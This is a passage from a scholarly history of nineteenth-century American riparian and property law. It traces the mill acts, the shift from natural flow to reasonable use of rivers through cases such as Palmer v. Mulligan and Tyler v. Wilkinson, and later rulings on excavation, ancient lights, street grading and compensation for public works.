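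The owners of the Billerica dam eventually had several statutes to rely on. The legislature chartered the Middlesex Canal company in 1793 to connect the Merrimack River with the Boston area, and the company built the dam in 1796 to feed the canal. In 1798 the legislature let the company own mills as well. In February 1816 it also incorporated the meadow owners as the Proprietors of the Sudbury Meadows, with power to clear obstructions from the river and to sue over unlawful ones.

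In 1828 the canal company built a new dam just below the old one. When the meadow owners sued, they offered to prove that the new dam was higher, tighter and broader, that it held water on their grass for longer, and that the company was letting other people's mills use some of the water. According to the statement of the case in OpenJurist's *40 Mass*. (1839), the company replied that its charter authorized the dam, and that anyone with a complaint should use the procedure in the canal acts if the water fed the canal, or in the mill acts if it drove the mills. Shaw, presiding at the trial, agreed that the dam was lawful for either purpose. The meadow owners accepted a dismissal so they could take his ruling to the full court.

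Twenty years later the farmers turned to the legislature. Thorson dates the main controversy from December 1858 to April 1862 and counts nine towns, two governors and eight committees involved. The farmers won at first. The Massachusetts General Court's *An Act In Relation To The Flowage Of The Meadows*, dated April 4, 1860, appointed commissioners to lower the dam by 33 inches and provided compensation for its owners from the state treasury.

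By then Charles Talbot and a partner owned the dam and ran large mills beside it. They asked the state's highest court to stop the commissioners, arguing that the act took their property for the private benefit of farmers. In *Talbot v. Hudson* (1860), Chief Justice Bigelow used the history of the mill acts against them. For generations the state had let mill owners flood farmland because mills indirectly helped the community. He reasoned that draining "many hundreds of acres" along more than twenty miles of river would also help the community, and he saw no good reason to favor one kind of industry over another. The legislature, he wrote, was only applying to the mill owner "the same rule which had been previously applied to the land-owner". Talbot's side also denied that lowering the dam would dry out the meadows, but Bigelow left that question to the legislature.

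Farmers had held a smaller version of this power since 1795. Another act of that year, Bigelow noted, let the owners of swamps and wet meadows drain them over a neighbor's objection and make him pay part of the cost. They could also open a mill's floodgates or cut a passage around its dam if they paid for the damage. The act fits better with a general willingness to override any owner who stood in the way of making land or water more productive than with a simple preference for mills over farms. It helped farmers who wanted to drain their swamps at the expense of those who wanted to keep their meadows as they were.

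The victory did not last. In the *Petition Of The Selectmen Of Billerica* (1861), the town's officers asked the legislature to repeal the 1860 act, and it suspended the act that year through *An Act To Suspend "An Act In Relation To The Flowage"*. In 1862 another committee reported, and Concord's inhabitants protested in the *Remonstrance Of The Inhabitants Of Concord*. The legislature then repealed the order, and the dam stayed as it was.

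Thorson blames the outcome on political corruption and ignorance of how the river worked. He credits Henry David Thoreau with eighteen months of anonymous research on its currents and sediment, and thinks the landowners, lawyers and engineers all erred by neglecting such research. If he is right, the farmers may have been mistaken about how much a lower dam would help them. The meadows turned to marsh and swamp, and much later became national wildlife refuges. People were still arguing about the dam when Ravi (2025), in *Conservation Commission asked to support removal of Billerica's Talbot Mill Dam*, reported that a council responsible for the rivers wanted to remove it, this time to let migrating fish back into about 35 miles of the main rivers.

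## From natural flow to reasonable use of rivers, 1805–1874

The mill acts dealt mainly with water that a dam pushed back onto the land above it. They gave little help to an owner who complained that a mill upstream was holding back his water or releasing it at the wrong hours. Judges decided those disputes under the common law. In 1800 the standard rule was natural flow, although the Connecticut cases show that courts did not always follow it. By 1874 most eastern courts had moved to the reasonable use rule. The change could leave an owner worse off than the mill acts did, because he collected nothing for water lost to a reasonable use upstream, while a farmer whose meadow lay under a millpond collected yearly damages.

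### *Palmer v. Mulligan*

Beriah Palmer and his partners owned a gristmill and a sawmill on the Hudson River at Stillwater, New York, where mills had stood for about forty years. Amos Mulligan and others then built a dam and mill about 200 yards upstream. Like Palmer's dam, the new one was a wing that ran diagonally out from the bank to catch part of the current. It pushed the current farther into the river, so logs meant for Palmer's sawmill tended to run past it. Palmer and his partners sued, and a jury found for Mulligan. In *Palmer v. Mulligan* (1805), five judges of the New York Supreme Court considered whether to order a new trial.

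Witnesses said the sawmill had once taken in 100 to 150 logs at a time and could now manage no more than 25. One thought the owners had lost as many as 400 logs in four years, worth £35 to £40 a hundred. At New York's old rate of eight shillings to the dollar, that is $350 to $400, or about $88 to $100 a year. Chief Justice James Kent quoted testimony that put the loss at $90 to $100 a year. A former sawyer added that he had to stop every day to clear away rubbish from the upper mill, which cost another eight shillings a day.

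The judges refused a new trial by three votes to two. Ambrose Spencer wrote that every dam slightly harms the mills below it by holding back water and increasing evaporation, and that he believed nobody had ever had a right to sue for this. He treated the harm as a loss without legal injury, like losing customers to a rival mill. Brockholst Livingston accepted the maxim against injuring a neighbor but wanted to limit it to "serious damage". Otherwise, he argued, the first person to dam a river would gain an exclusive right for some distance along it, and the public would lose the benefit of "competition and rivalry".

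Smith Thompson, dissenting, thought that forty years of use entitled Palmer to the water as he had always had it. Kent thought Palmer was entitled to it even without the forty years, because nobody could divert a river from its natural course to a neighbor's injury. But Kent would have excused slight evaporation or an occasional change in the current, and said that such cases depended on how serious the injury was. So none of the judges who gave reasons applied a strict natural flow rule. They disagreed mostly about how badly the new dam had hurt Palmer, and the evidence favored the dissenters. Livingston described the main harm as having to bring logs "a very little farther round" in the river, which leaves out most of the testimony. Mulligan's witnesses said that Palmer had trouble before the new dam, but they did not deny that it had grown worse.

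Kent's view gained support in *Sackrider v. Beers* (1813), in which the New York Supreme Court upheld damages for mill owners whose neighbors had diverted their water. The judges wrote in a short, unsigned opinion that the defendants could build a mill but had to use the water without injuring the owners downstream. They cited a page of Kent's dissent in *Palmer* as authority.

### *Platt v. Johnson*

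Thompson had the chance to explain himself in *Platt v. Johnson & Root* (1818), this time as chief justice. Platt had run a sawmill on Cincinnatus Creek since 1797 and later added a gristmill. In 1809 the owners of a farm about 330 yards upstream built a dam and a fulling mill, which thickened woven cloth, and in 1812 they added a wool-carding machine. Johnson and Root, who later bought these works, needed more water than Platt did, so in dry weather they shut their gate until their pond filled. In 1816, the driest season anyone had known there, they once kept it shut for nearly three days. Platt's mill stopped, and his customers carried their grain to other mills.

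A jury awarded Platt $25, subject to the full court's opinion on the law. He may have lost less than three days' work. In dry weather his gristmill ground 10 to 20 bushels a day, so in three idle days he lost 30 to 60 bushels of grinding. With a full head of water, the mill could grind 60 or 70 bushels a day. If the water that Johnson and Root finally released drove it at full speed for one day, and if his customers waited, Platt could have caught up.

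The court gave judgment to Johnson and Root, so Platt did not recover his $25. Thompson pointed out that they had not diverted the stream, wasted the water or held it longer than their machinery required. Platt had not used the creek long enough to claim a right by prescription, the ground on which Thompson had dissented in 1805. Platt's only remaining argument was that he had built first. Thompson thought it "dangerous and pernicious" to let the first mill on a stream control all the water above it. If one owner's lawful use made the stream less useful to another, that was a consequence of their equal rights and not a legal infringement.

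Thompson did not explain why the natural flow rule failed to help Platt. Three days without water is a large change to a stream, and under a strict version of the rule Platt could have complained whether or not he had built first. Thompson seems to have thought the rule covered diverting a stream but not delaying it.

Upstream owners could still lose in court. *Merritt v. Brinkerhoff* (1820) had facts close to those of *Platt* but the opposite result. According to the legal scholar Carol Rose's *Property and Persuasion* (1994), a downstream owner complained that a dam above him stopped the stream and then released it in torrents. A jury found this unreasonable, and the New York judges upheld the verdict because the lower owners had a right to a "fair participation" in the water.

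### *Tyler v. Wilkinson*

Joseph Story, a US Supreme Court justice who also heard cases in the lower federal courts of New England, gave the best-known statement of the new rule in *Tyler v. Wilkinson* (1827). The case concerned the falls at Pawtucket, on the border between Rhode Island and Massachusetts. Mill owners on both banks had built a dam there by 1718. A channel called Sergeant's Trench left the river just above the dam and rejoined it just below. People had dug or widened the trench around 1714 to let fish pass. It failed as a fishway, and in about 1730 the owners of the land built a mill on it for making anchors. Other mills followed. In 1792 a second dam went up about 330 feet upstream of the first, and its pond came to supply the trench.

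Owners at the lower dam claimed that the trench mills had a right only to water that the lower dam's owners did not want for their present mills or any they might build. They also said the trench was taking more water than it used to.

Before turning to the facts, Story set out the general law of rivers. He wrote that an owner could use the water "in its natural current, without diminution or obstruction". A few sentences later he explained that he did not mean to forbid all diminution, since that "would be to deny any valuable use" of the water. The law had to allow "a reasonable use".

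Story could state both rules because he derived them from the same idea, that all the owners along a river have an equal right to it. No owner could take the river away from the others or insist that they leave it untouched. An owner could reduce, slow or speed up the current as long as the change was not "positively and sensibly injurious" to the others. This test allowed a pond that lost a little water to evaporation, but not a ditch that left the next waterwheel dry. The natural flow rule survived, with an exception for changes too small to hurt anyone.

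This test was stricter than the one in *Platt*, where a mill owner had lost even though the change had stopped the mill for days. Story nevertheless cited *Platt* in support. He also cited *Merritt v. Parker*, in which the New Jersey Supreme Court had protected the first man to build a dam, although Story said building first gave no exclusive right. He had warned at the start that he would not try to reconcile everything judges had said on the subject.

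Under Story's rule, an owner could gain an exclusive right only by a grant from the others or by twenty years of uninterrupted use. The trench mills could therefore keep the amount of water that had usually flowed in the trench over the previous twenty years, even in a dry season, but no more. The trench owners said that the opening feeding the trench was about four feet wide and fifteen or sixteen inches deep, and that nobody had altered it since shortly after the upper dam was built. Any water not yet claimed in this way remained the "inheritance" of all the riparian owners.

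Story rejected the lower owners' claim that they could shut off the trench whenever they wanted new mills, because nobody would invest in a mill on such "ruinous conditions". His ruling protected an investment, as Kinsey had done in 1795, but it also stopped the investors from expanding in ways that harmed their neighbors.

According to Lauer (1963), in *The Common Law Background of the Riparian Doctrine*, the trench owners' long use and a written agreement among earlier owners ultimately decided the case. The result did not depend on the passage on reasonable use that made the case famous.

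### How the treatises spread the rule

Story used a treatise on the law of watercourses that Joseph Angell, a Rhode Island lawyer, had published in 1824. Story wrote that he had read all the cases in "Mr. Angell's valuable work", as well as others he had found himself. Angell's later editions drew on Story's opinion and described a riparian owner as having a right, equal to his neighbors', to use the stream as it passed, but not as owning the water. A lawyer who had the treatise could find this rule and the decisions behind it without a set of New York or English reports.

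Kent reached more readers with his *Commentaries on American Law*, a textbook that went through more than a dozen editions. In the third volume, published in 1828 after he had left the bench, he began like Story with each owner's equal right to the stream as it had always run, without diminution. He then gave a more practical rule, which Lauer quotes, that an owner had to use the water "in a reasonable manner" and not "destroy, or render useless, or materially diminish" its use by the owners below.

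Rose thinks Kent borrowed this rule indirectly from New York's own decisions, through *Tyler v. Wilkinson*, which Kent cited. The wording also resembles Kent's 1805 dissent in *Palmer*, where he asked whether the new dam "materially and permanently" injured the old mill. Readers of the *Commentaries* may therefore have learned a version of the rule closer to that dissent than to Livingston's opinion.

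Lauer traces the rule partly to France. Kent cited the Napoleonic Code of 1804, under which judges were to settle disputes among riparian owners case by case, and Lauer thinks the code also influenced Story's opinion. French law may have encouraged both men, but the American rule probably did not originate there. Connecticut's flexible rule dates from 1783, before the code, and Livingston cited no French law in 1805.

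Lawyers and judges elsewhere soon used the same few authorities. In the Vermont case *Martin v. Bigelow*, a lawyer named Royce cited the New York decisions and the 1783 Connecticut decision to argue that first use of a stream gave no exclusive right to it. In *Pugh v. Wheeler* (1836), the Supreme Court of North Carolina let each owner use a stream for profit while respecting the rights of owners above and below. By 1874, judges in New Hampshire, South Carolina, Georgia, Iowa, Wisconsin, Oregon and Alabama had cited Thompson's opinion in the New York Supreme Court's *Platt v. Johnson & Root*, according to the list of later citations published with the case.

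The borrowing did not always make the rule clearer. In 1845 the Court of Appeals of South Carolina quoted Kent and Story together as if they had said the same thing. It explained that an owner used the water reasonably if he did not injure the owner above him, a test that, on its own, would have let Platt keep his $25.

### What counted as reasonable

The Illinois case *Evans v. Merriweather* (1842) was about two steam mills. Melanie Moultry explains in her case brief, *Evans v. Merriweather*, that the mills stood on adjoining properties and that each needed water from the same stream and from a well to run its engine. During a drought, the stream could not supply enough water for Evans's mill, the upper one. One of Evans's laborers built a dam that diverted the entire stream into Evans's well. Merriweather sued and won a verdict, which the state supreme court upheld.

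Justice Samuel Lockwood distinguished natural wants, such as water for drinking, the household and livestock, from artificial ones. An upstream owner could satisfy his natural wants first, even if he used up the stream. Artificial wants included manufacturing and, in a climate like that of Illinois, irrigation. No owner could take all the water for these purposes when others needed it, and a jury would decide whether he had taken more than his fair share. Evans lost because he had taken all the water to run an engine. The distinction gave farmers priority when they watered livestock, but treated them the same as manufacturers when they irrigated fields.

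Massachusetts came to reasonable use more slowly. In *Colburn v. Richards* (1816), which Rose describes, Chief Justice Parker ruled for a mill owner against a man diverting water upstream for irrigation. Parker distinguished an earlier case that an irrigator had won, because the downstream owner there had "merely enjoyed the natural benefit of the stream" and had built nothing. In *Hatch v. Dwight* (1821), he ruled that the first owner to build a dam and mill was entitled to enough water to run it, even if this made his neighbors' sites useless. Massachusetts, which led the country in textile manufacturing, thus gave water to whoever invested first.

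Shaw discussed both rules in *Cary v. Daniels* (1844). A group of owners had held two mills with a dam between them, then sold the mills separately, each "free from all incumbrances". After a flood carried off the dam, Daniels, who had the lower mill, built a higher dam that backed water onto Cary's wheel. According to Wahl, the jury gave Cary $300 for the extra height and another $100 because Daniels refused to open the gates at high water, though the former owners had apparently opened them. Shaw allowed the $300 but refused the $100, because Cary could have had a promise about the gates written into the sale and had not.

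In the same opinion, Shaw described a reasonable use as one that fitted "the usages and wants of the community" and left other owners free to make a similar use. But if a stretch of river had only enough fall for one dam, the first person to build one could keep it. In *Elliot v. Fitchburg Railroad* (1852), which involved an upstream diversion, Shaw ruled that all owners had an equal right to a just and reasonable use.

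English judges made the same change at about the same time. In *Bealey v. Shaw* (1805), a dispute between mills on the crowded River Irwell, one judge favored the first owner to use the water. Others still protected long-established uses, and Rose thinks that by *Mason v. Hill* (1833) the judges no longer knew which rule governed. In *Embrey v. Owen* (1851), another case about an upstream diversion, the Court of Exchequer adopted reasonable use. It relied on Kent and Story, so English law took its modern rule on rivers from the United States.

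In *Tyler*, Story had excused changes to a stream that did no real harm. The Michigan case *Dumont v. Kellogg* (1874) went further and excused harmful changes if the use was reasonable. Dumont built a dam above Kellogg's mill, and his pond reduced the stream because more water evaporated and soaked into the ground. Kellogg won at trial under instructions that made Dumont liable for this reduction, but the Michigan Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Justice Thomas Cooley distinguished the dam from a diversion that carried the water away for good, which would have been wrongful in itself. A riparian owner who used the water and returned it to the stream was liable only if his use was unreasonable, given the others' equal rights, so Kellogg could not win merely by proving that the flow had fallen or that his mill had suffered.

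By then juries had a fairly settled list of things to consider. The size of the stream mattered because a dam that barely affected the Hudson could shut off a creek for days. The kind of use also mattered. Household use took priority over factory use, and a wheel that returned its water did less damage than a boiler that turned it to steam. Jurors could ask what other owners in the area usually did and whether an upstream mill had held the water longer than its work required. They also had to consider how much the lower owner suffered. No court gave these factors fixed weights. Livingston had said in 1805 that each case had to depend on its own circumstances and that "the fewer precedents of this kind which are set, the better."

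### Storing the night flow

To see what the change meant in practice, suppose two mills like the 22.7-horsepower one described earlier share a stream, each with ten feet of head and 20 cubic feet of water per second. The upper mill works twelve hours a day, and its owner shuts the gates every night. This stores 20 × 12 × 3,600, or 864,000, cubic feet of water, enough to raise a twenty-acre pond by about one foot. During the day he can then use 40 cubic feet per second and double his power to about 45.4 horsepower.

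The lower mill normally grinds grain day and night. Its wheel can take only 20 cubic feet per second, so the extra water that arrives during the day runs over the dam. At night the mill stands idle. Suppose storing water is worth $3 a day to the upper owner and costs the lower owner $1 a day.

Under a strict natural flow rule, the lower owner wins because the water no longer reaches him when it naturally would, even though he gets the same amount each day. He would win even if he never worked at night, because the change itself violates his right. If he can get an injunction, he can sell his consent for anything between $1 and $3 a day.

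If the first user has the better right, the owner of an older gristmill can stop the upper owner from storing water. But if the upper owner was already filling his pond every night when the gristmill opened, the gristmill's owner has to accept the stream as he found it. Prescription would also protect the upper owner after twenty years.

Story's test in *Tyler* favors the lower owner, since losing half his working hours is a real injury. But if he worked only by day, he would lose, because storing the water at night would not harm him.

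The upper owner probably wins under *Platt*, as long as he holds back only the water his machinery needs. Under the later version of reasonable use, both mills serve artificial wants, so neither has priority and a jury has to decide. The jurors might ask whether mills in the area usually store water at night, whether the pond is too large for the stream, and whether the lower owner could use the daytime surplus by fitting a larger wheel. If a farm downstream needed water for its cattle, the upper owner would have to let enough through for them.

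If the jury finds the storage reasonable, the upper owner keeps his whole $3 and the lower owner bears the $1 loss. A rule like the mill acts would make the upper owner pay that $1, but he would still have $2, so the storage would still be worthwhile. The lower owner also has trouble selling his consent in advance, because neither man knows how a jury will decide.

### Rival mills and the dispute over *Palmer* and *Platt*

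Horwitz treated *Palmer* and *Platt* as turning points. In a passage Wahl quotes, he wrote that they introduced the "entirely novel view" that judges should compare the efficiency of competing uses when deciding what counted as an injury. After that, in his account, the losses people suffered and the injuries the law recognized "began to diverge." He thought *Palmer* abandoned an old rule that let an owner recover for any obstruction of the natural flow, and began the idea that owning property means above all a right to develop it for business.

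Wahl reread the cases and found judges applying old principles to new facts. The *Palmer* court had split three to two, and the majority thought the damage slight. Palmer's mills had burned twice, and his rivals had built their mill a year or two before he last rebuilt, so it was unclear who had been there first. She also noticed that the parties in *Palmer*, *Platt* and *Cary* all owned mills. The same is true of *Tyler* and *Evans*. These cases are therefore weak evidence that courts were taking property from farmers and giving it to industry.

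Her reading of *Platt* is less convincing. She says that Platt lost mainly because he had not connected his loss to the defendants' actions. But according to the reported facts, his mill stopped while their gate was shut, and Thompson did not dispute this. Thompson accepted that the stream had become less useful to Platt but denied that this infringed Platt's rights. Horwitz described this distinction between loss and legal injury, but it was not entirely new. Bracton's miller also had no remedy, and Spencer relied on the same comparison in 1805.

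Horwitz's claim about efficiency goes further than the opinions do. Neither court compared what the two mills earned. Livingston came closest when he praised competition because the public benefits from having several mills, but he did not argue that Mulligan's was better than Palmer's. Thompson rested his opinion on the owners' equal rights.

Wahl and Horwitz focus on different parts of the *Cary* opinion. According to Wahl, Horwitz used the case to show that Shaw excused mills from covering their own costs and let some owners take more than their share. She replies that Daniels did have to pay $300 for his higher dam. She is right about the result, but Shaw also said that if a fall had room for only one dam, the first builder could keep it. That gives the first builder more than an equal share, and Horwitz had good reason to find it important.

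The rivalry between mills does not completely answer Horwitz, because he could say that the law favored new businesses over established ones. The newcomers won in *Palmer* and *Platt*, and Dumont got a new trial. But Evans and Daniels lost, and Story would not let the Pawtucket trench owners expand. Ohio also looks different from the states Wahl discusses. *The Legal Form of Liberalism* (Krauss, 1985) found that Ohio's stream and nuisance cases usually involved a conflict between a natural use of property and a technological one. Defendants could justify the harm by showing their own use was reasonable, which helped protect mill owners and railroads from liability. Krauss concluded that the Ohio cases tended to support Horwitz.

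In one respect, reasonable use protected owners who left their land undeveloped better than Massachusetts's earlier rule of first occupancy. Under *Hatch v. Dwight*, a farmer could lose the value of an undeveloped waterfall as soon as a neighbor built a dam. *Tyler* let him keep his equal right to the water for twenty years or more, so he could use it later or sell it. Horwitz's account does not easily explain why Massachusetts, the leading manufacturing state, was so late to adopt a rule that he thought favored manufacturers. One possible reason is that first occupancy had already served the state's mill owners well.

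### Rose's explanation

Rose divides the cases by whether the harm ran upstream or downstream. When a new dam backed water onto the wheel above it, the dispute usually involved two neighbors who could easily find each other and make a deal, whichever of them the law favored, so a firm rule worked well enough. But a mill that held back or diverted a stream might affect everybody below it. Under the natural flow rule, its owner would have needed permission from all of them.

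Suppose that storing the night flow still earns the upper owner $3 a day, but there are now twelve mills below him and each loses 20 cents. Their total loss is $2.40, so the storage is worth 60 cents a day more than it costs. But if each lower owner can veto the storage, he will probably never manage to buy the agreement of all twelve. If he could instead do whatever he liked, and each lower mill lost 50 cents, the twelve would be losing $6 to earn him $3, and they would have to organize and share the cost of paying him to stop. Rose thinks courts turned to reasonable use because it could allow modest changes and forbid excessive ones without requiring all these people to bargain.

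The decisions give Rose's explanation considerable support. In 1828, ten years after *Platt*, a New York chancery judge decided a dispute over backed-up water without mentioning reasonable use. The lower owner had to lower his dam or pay damages if it raised the water above its natural level at the boundary. Massachusetts continued to favor the first builder in such cases, yet it adopted reasonable use quickly once complaints about upstream diversions reached its highest court. England's adoption of the rule in *Embrey* also fits her explanation. Rose extends it to polluted streams, which could also harm many people downstream.

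She adds that a river used for power is worth most if owners pass the water along, since the next mill can reuse it. She compares the river to a dictionary in a town library, which everyone can consult as long as nobody tears out the pages. Miners and irrigators in the American West took water from streams and returned little of it, and western courts gave a fixed right to whoever had taken it first. Rivers in both regions had many users, but her comparison explains why eastern states did not adopt the western rule.

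Rose's account fits the groups of cases better than it fits some of the individual disputes. Palmer and Mulligan were 200 yards apart, and Platt's mill was only 330 yards below the dam that stopped it. These neighbors could have bargained as easily as the owners of two adjoining dams. The judges did worry about other people on the river, but not always the ones Rose emphasizes. Thompson objected that Platt's claim would reach the whole stream above Platt's mill, so he was thinking of upstream owners who might want to build. That is still a problem of too many people having to agree, but the people are upstream rather than downstream.

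Some decisions do not fit at all. Connecticut had its flexible rule long before factories crowded its streams, and Kinsey was as strict as he could be about the diversion in *Merritt v. Parker*. Rose herself notes an exception, *Bemis v. Upham* (1832), in which the Massachusetts court ordered an equitable adjustment between two dams on the Charles River. The owners had finished the dams within three months of each other, so a rule based on priority may have seemed arbitrary.

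Neither Rose nor Wahl explains why the losing owner had to go without compensation. The difficulty of bargaining with twelve mills is a good reason to deny each of them a veto, but a court could have let the upper owner store his water and pay each mill its 20 cents. Judges and juries already assessed damages of this kind under the mill acts. Requiring compensation would have been expensive on a long river, where some losses would be too small to justify a lawsuit. That may explain why nobody paid for a little evaporation, but it does not explain *Platt*, which involved only one mill and one gate, and in which a jury had already set damages at $25.

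## Harm the law declined to compensate: excavation, light, streets and railroads, 1815–1883

Platt's idle mill was an example of loss without legal injury. To win a suit, a landowner had to prove that he had suffered harm and that the defendant had invaded one of his rights. Juries measured the harm and judges defined the right. If judges defined it too narrowly to cover his loss, the landowner recovered nothing, however large the loss. In 1800 the standard examples of such loss were lost trade and lost views. By the 1850s American courts had added undermined houses, darkened rooms and blocked streams.

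### Digging beside a house

In 1802 a man named Thurston bought a lot at the top of Beacon Hill in Boston. Two years later he built a brick house there, two feet from the lot's western edge, with a foundation fifteen feet deep. The town owned the land to the west until 1811, when it sold to Hancock and others, who began to dig the hill away. They stayed five or six feet from the boundary but dug down about forty-five feet. Thurston warned them that he would hold them responsible. The slope gave way and left part of his foundation bare, so he moved his family out and took the house down to save the materials.

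In *Thurston v. Hancock* (1815), Chief Justice Parker ruled that Thurston could recover for the soil that had slid away but not for the house. Parker accepted the maxim against injuring a neighbor but thought it protected only rights the neighbor already had. A homeowner might gain such a right through long use, but no court had recognized one in less than twenty years, and Thurston had been there for about ten. In Parker's view, Thurston had "built at his peril" because he knew the shape of the hill and could have set the house farther back or bargained with the town for a promise not to dig.

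Six years later, in *Hatch v. Dwight*, Parker gave the first man to build a mill a right to the water he needed, but he never explained why the first man to build a house deserved less protection. One possible reason is that a small waterfall may have room for only one mill, while two neighbors on a hill can both build if they take precautions.

The rule about houses was older than Parker. In *Gilmore v. Driscoll* (1877), Chief Justice Gray traced it to an English decision from the reign of Charles I. A man had built at the edge of his land, his neighbor's digging had brought the house down, and the judges denied him a remedy because he should not have built so close. According to the report, he could have sued if his soil had fallen into the pit. The English judge Comyns later repeated both halves of the rule in a digest, and Gray called this the most authoritative English statement of the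 rule before the Revolution. Parker found one older case in which a plaintiff recovered after a neighbor's new cellar brought down half his house, but the defendants had objected only to the wording of the complaint. *Thurston* is therefore poor evidence that American judges were changing the law to help developers.

Parker had more choice about the damages. The diggers had wrongfully brought down Thurston's soil, and Thurston had lost his house as a result. English courts later let a plaintiff in this position recover for the building too, if the ground would have sunk without the building's weight. Gray conceded that Thurston's ground might have slid even without the house, but he refused to change a rule that had governed all land in Massachusetts for sixty years.

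An editor who annotated Parker's opinion thought the whole ruling was wrong. He distinguished between losing an advantage, such as light that crosses a neighbor's vacant lot, and losing the ground under one's house. He argued that it was "quite as lawful" for Thurston to build up as for his neighbors to dig down, and that a jury should have decided whether a forty-four-foot pit was a normal use of land in Boston. The objection is strong because Parker's advice to build farther back assumes that an owner can guess how deep his neighbor will dig, and a house safe from a pit of that depth would probably have needed a much larger lot.

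The rule also fits awkwardly with the claim that the law turned against owners who left their land alone, because it protected untouched land better than buildings. Massachusetts held a digger strictly liable for damage to soil in its natural state, however careful he had been, but an owner could recover for a building only by proving negligence. In *Gilmore*, the plaintiff received $95 for her soil and nothing for her fences and shrubbery.

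### Ancient lights

Parker had assumed in *Thurston* that the owner of an old house could keep its light. Under the English doctrine of ancient lights, someone whose windows had received light across a neighbor's land for twenty years could stop the neighbor from blocking them.

The leading American case against the doctrine came from the village of Clinton, New York. According to Quimbee's *Parker v. Foote*, a case brief, Foote owned two lots there and in 1808 sold one to Joseph Stebbins, who built a house with windows overlooking the other. In 1832, when the windows had been there for twenty-four years, Foote filled the space beside the house with a store. The person who had bought the house from Stebbins sued and won a verdict.

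In 1838 Justice Bronson of the New York Supreme Court set the verdict aside because the trial judge had not let the jury decide whether the long use implied an agreement. He also rejected the doctrine of ancient lights altogether. Someone who uses a path across his neighbor's field for twenty years can gain a right to it, because the neighbor could have sued and his silence suggests that he once agreed. But a window does the neighbor no legal wrong, so he can't sue over it. Under the doctrine, he could keep his right to build only by putting up a wall twenty or fifty feet high "for the sole purpose of annoying his neighbor". Bronson thought the doctrine might "do well enough in England" but would cause great mischief in America's "growing cities and villages", where a lot is worth little if its owner can't build on it.

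Bronson also doubted that the doctrine had ever been New York law. The state's constitution had adopted the common law as it stood on April 19, 1775. He found only two English trial rulings in favor of the twenty-year rule before then, and the King's Bench did not approve it until 1786. He was right about the twenty years, since an Elizabethan court had refused to protect windows that had been there for thirty or forty. But English law had protected truly ancient windows long before 1775, and three years before Bronson wrote, Chief Justice Savage, in *Mahan v. Brown*, had called the right to sue over them "too well settled to require discussion". Bronson did not need to decide the point, because Stebbins had testified that he enjoyed the light only as a favor. Cowen, one of the three judges, agreed only that the question should have gone to the jury.

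Other states reached the same result by different routes. An Illinois judge complained in *Gerber v. Grabel* (1854) that courts that worried about the owners of vacant land had "cut the knot they could not untie". By 1873 Illinois had reversed its position, and in *Guest v. Reynolds* Chief Justice Breese wrote for the court that the English doctrine was unsuited to American conditions. In Massachusetts the legislature ended the doctrine by statute in 1852. The state's Supreme Judicial Court explained in 1858 that under English common law, more than twenty years of open use before the statute was at least good evidence of a right to light.

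Changing the rule may not have changed what people built. If the store was worth more to Foote than the light was to his neighbor, he might have built it in England too, after paying for the neighbor's consent. Wahl notes that such deals can fail when a builder has many neighbors, which supports Bronson's worry about towns, though the case before him involved only two lots.

On Beacon Hill and in Clinton, owners of existing houses lost to people who wanted to change the land next door. Both sides were developing their property, and the judges chose the newer project over the older one, as the New York court had done in *Palmer* and *Platt*.

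### Lowering the street

When a public official did the damage, the owner could also invoke the Massachusetts constitution, which promised "reasonable compensation" whenever the public needed to appropriate someone's property. Callender's house in Boston had stood for twenty years when Marsh, a surveyor of highways, dug down the streets beside it. Callender sued Marsh over the digging, which, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism*, weakened the foundation and caused walls to crumble.

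In *Callender v. Marsh* (1823), Parker set aside the verdict and ruled for the surveyor. A statute told surveyors to keep the streets safe and convenient, and he thought this included cutting down a steep hill. The constitution did not help Callender because courts had always limited the promise of compensation to property "actually taken and appropriated". When the public laid out the street, it acquired the right to use it, including the right to dig it down. Parker compared the case to a fort or a schoolhouse on public land. Either might lower the value of the house next door, but nobody imagined the public had to pay for the loss.

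Parker also thought that Callender could have protected himself, because people who buy lots on a hill are "supposed to calculate the chance" that a growing city will lower the street, and they can offer less for the land. This argument is reasonable once everyone knows the rule, but it is weaker for the first person to lose under it, who may have paid full price because he expected the city to compensate him. Parker partly anticipated this objection by saying that towns had often raised or lowered streets without anyone claiming damages. As in *Thurston*, he also had existing law on his side, since English judges had disapproved of an earlier decision that seemed to favor owners like Callender.

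He was uncomfortable with the result. He admitted that a few people might contribute "much more than" their share to the public convenience, and suggested that the legislature provide compensation, part of which could come from neighbors whose property had risen in value.

The legislature took up the main suggestion in its Revised Statutes of 1836. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court recounted in 1853 that the statutes let an owner claim damages when a town repaired a street by raising or lowering it. The judges in *Garrity v. City of Boston* later explained that people had considered the old rule "an injustice". The rule therefore lasted only about thirteen years in Massachusetts after *Callender*, but Gillman and colleagues write that most state courts of the period drew Parker's line between physically taking property and merely lowering its value.

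### How public works got cheaper

Builders of canals, harbors and dams relied on this line to avoid paying for harm outside the land they took. Lawyers for a Wisconsin dam company collected examples in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pumpelly v. Green Bay Company* (1871). At Albany, the builders of a basin in the Hudson River cut ships off from a man's docks, and he received no compensation. In Pennsylvania, a canal company's dam backed water into a mill's channel and reduced its power. The court held that the mill's owner had to bear the loss unless the state chose "out of grace" to pay. In Milwaukee, the city cut a new harbor entrance, and lake water came through and washed away much of a shipyard. The losers in these cases were businesses. Courts often protected a mill's water power against a rival's dam, but the Pennsylvania mill owner got no such protection against the canal company's dam.

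Even an owner whose land the builder took could receive little, because some laws let juries subtract his gains from the project. Massachusetts had let juries do this in mill cases since 1824. Suppose a railroad takes a strip worth $150 from a farm and cuts a field in two, which lowers the value of the remaining land by $200. The farmer has lost $350. But the company also opens a depot nearby, which raises the value of his remaining land by $300, so the jury awards him $50. If the depot had added $400, he would have received nothing.

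The argument for subtracting the farmer's $300 gain from his compensation is that he would otherwise be paid twice, once by the company and again through the higher value of his remaining land. With the $50 he collects, he is as well off as he was before the railroad came. But if the tracks miss his neighbor's farm and the depot raises its value by the same $300, the neighbor keeps all of it. The farmer has in effect paid $300 for a benefit that his neighbor gets free. He also loses his strip of land immediately, while his gain is a jury's guess and may disappear if the depot closes in five years.

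Under a narrower rule, the jury could subtract the gain only from the damage to the remaining land. The farmer would then get nothing for his divided field but would still receive $150 for the strip. Ohio's 1851 constitution went further and forbade juries to deduct benefits from compensation.

Courts also barred private suits over harm that a plaintiff shared with the public. Blood and his fellow plaintiffs owned mills on Stony Brook in Massachusetts, where a railroad company replaced its wooden pile bridge with a stone one. The new bridge narrowed the channel, backing water onto the mills and making it harder to bring logs up from the Merrimack River. Referees awarded damages for both problems.

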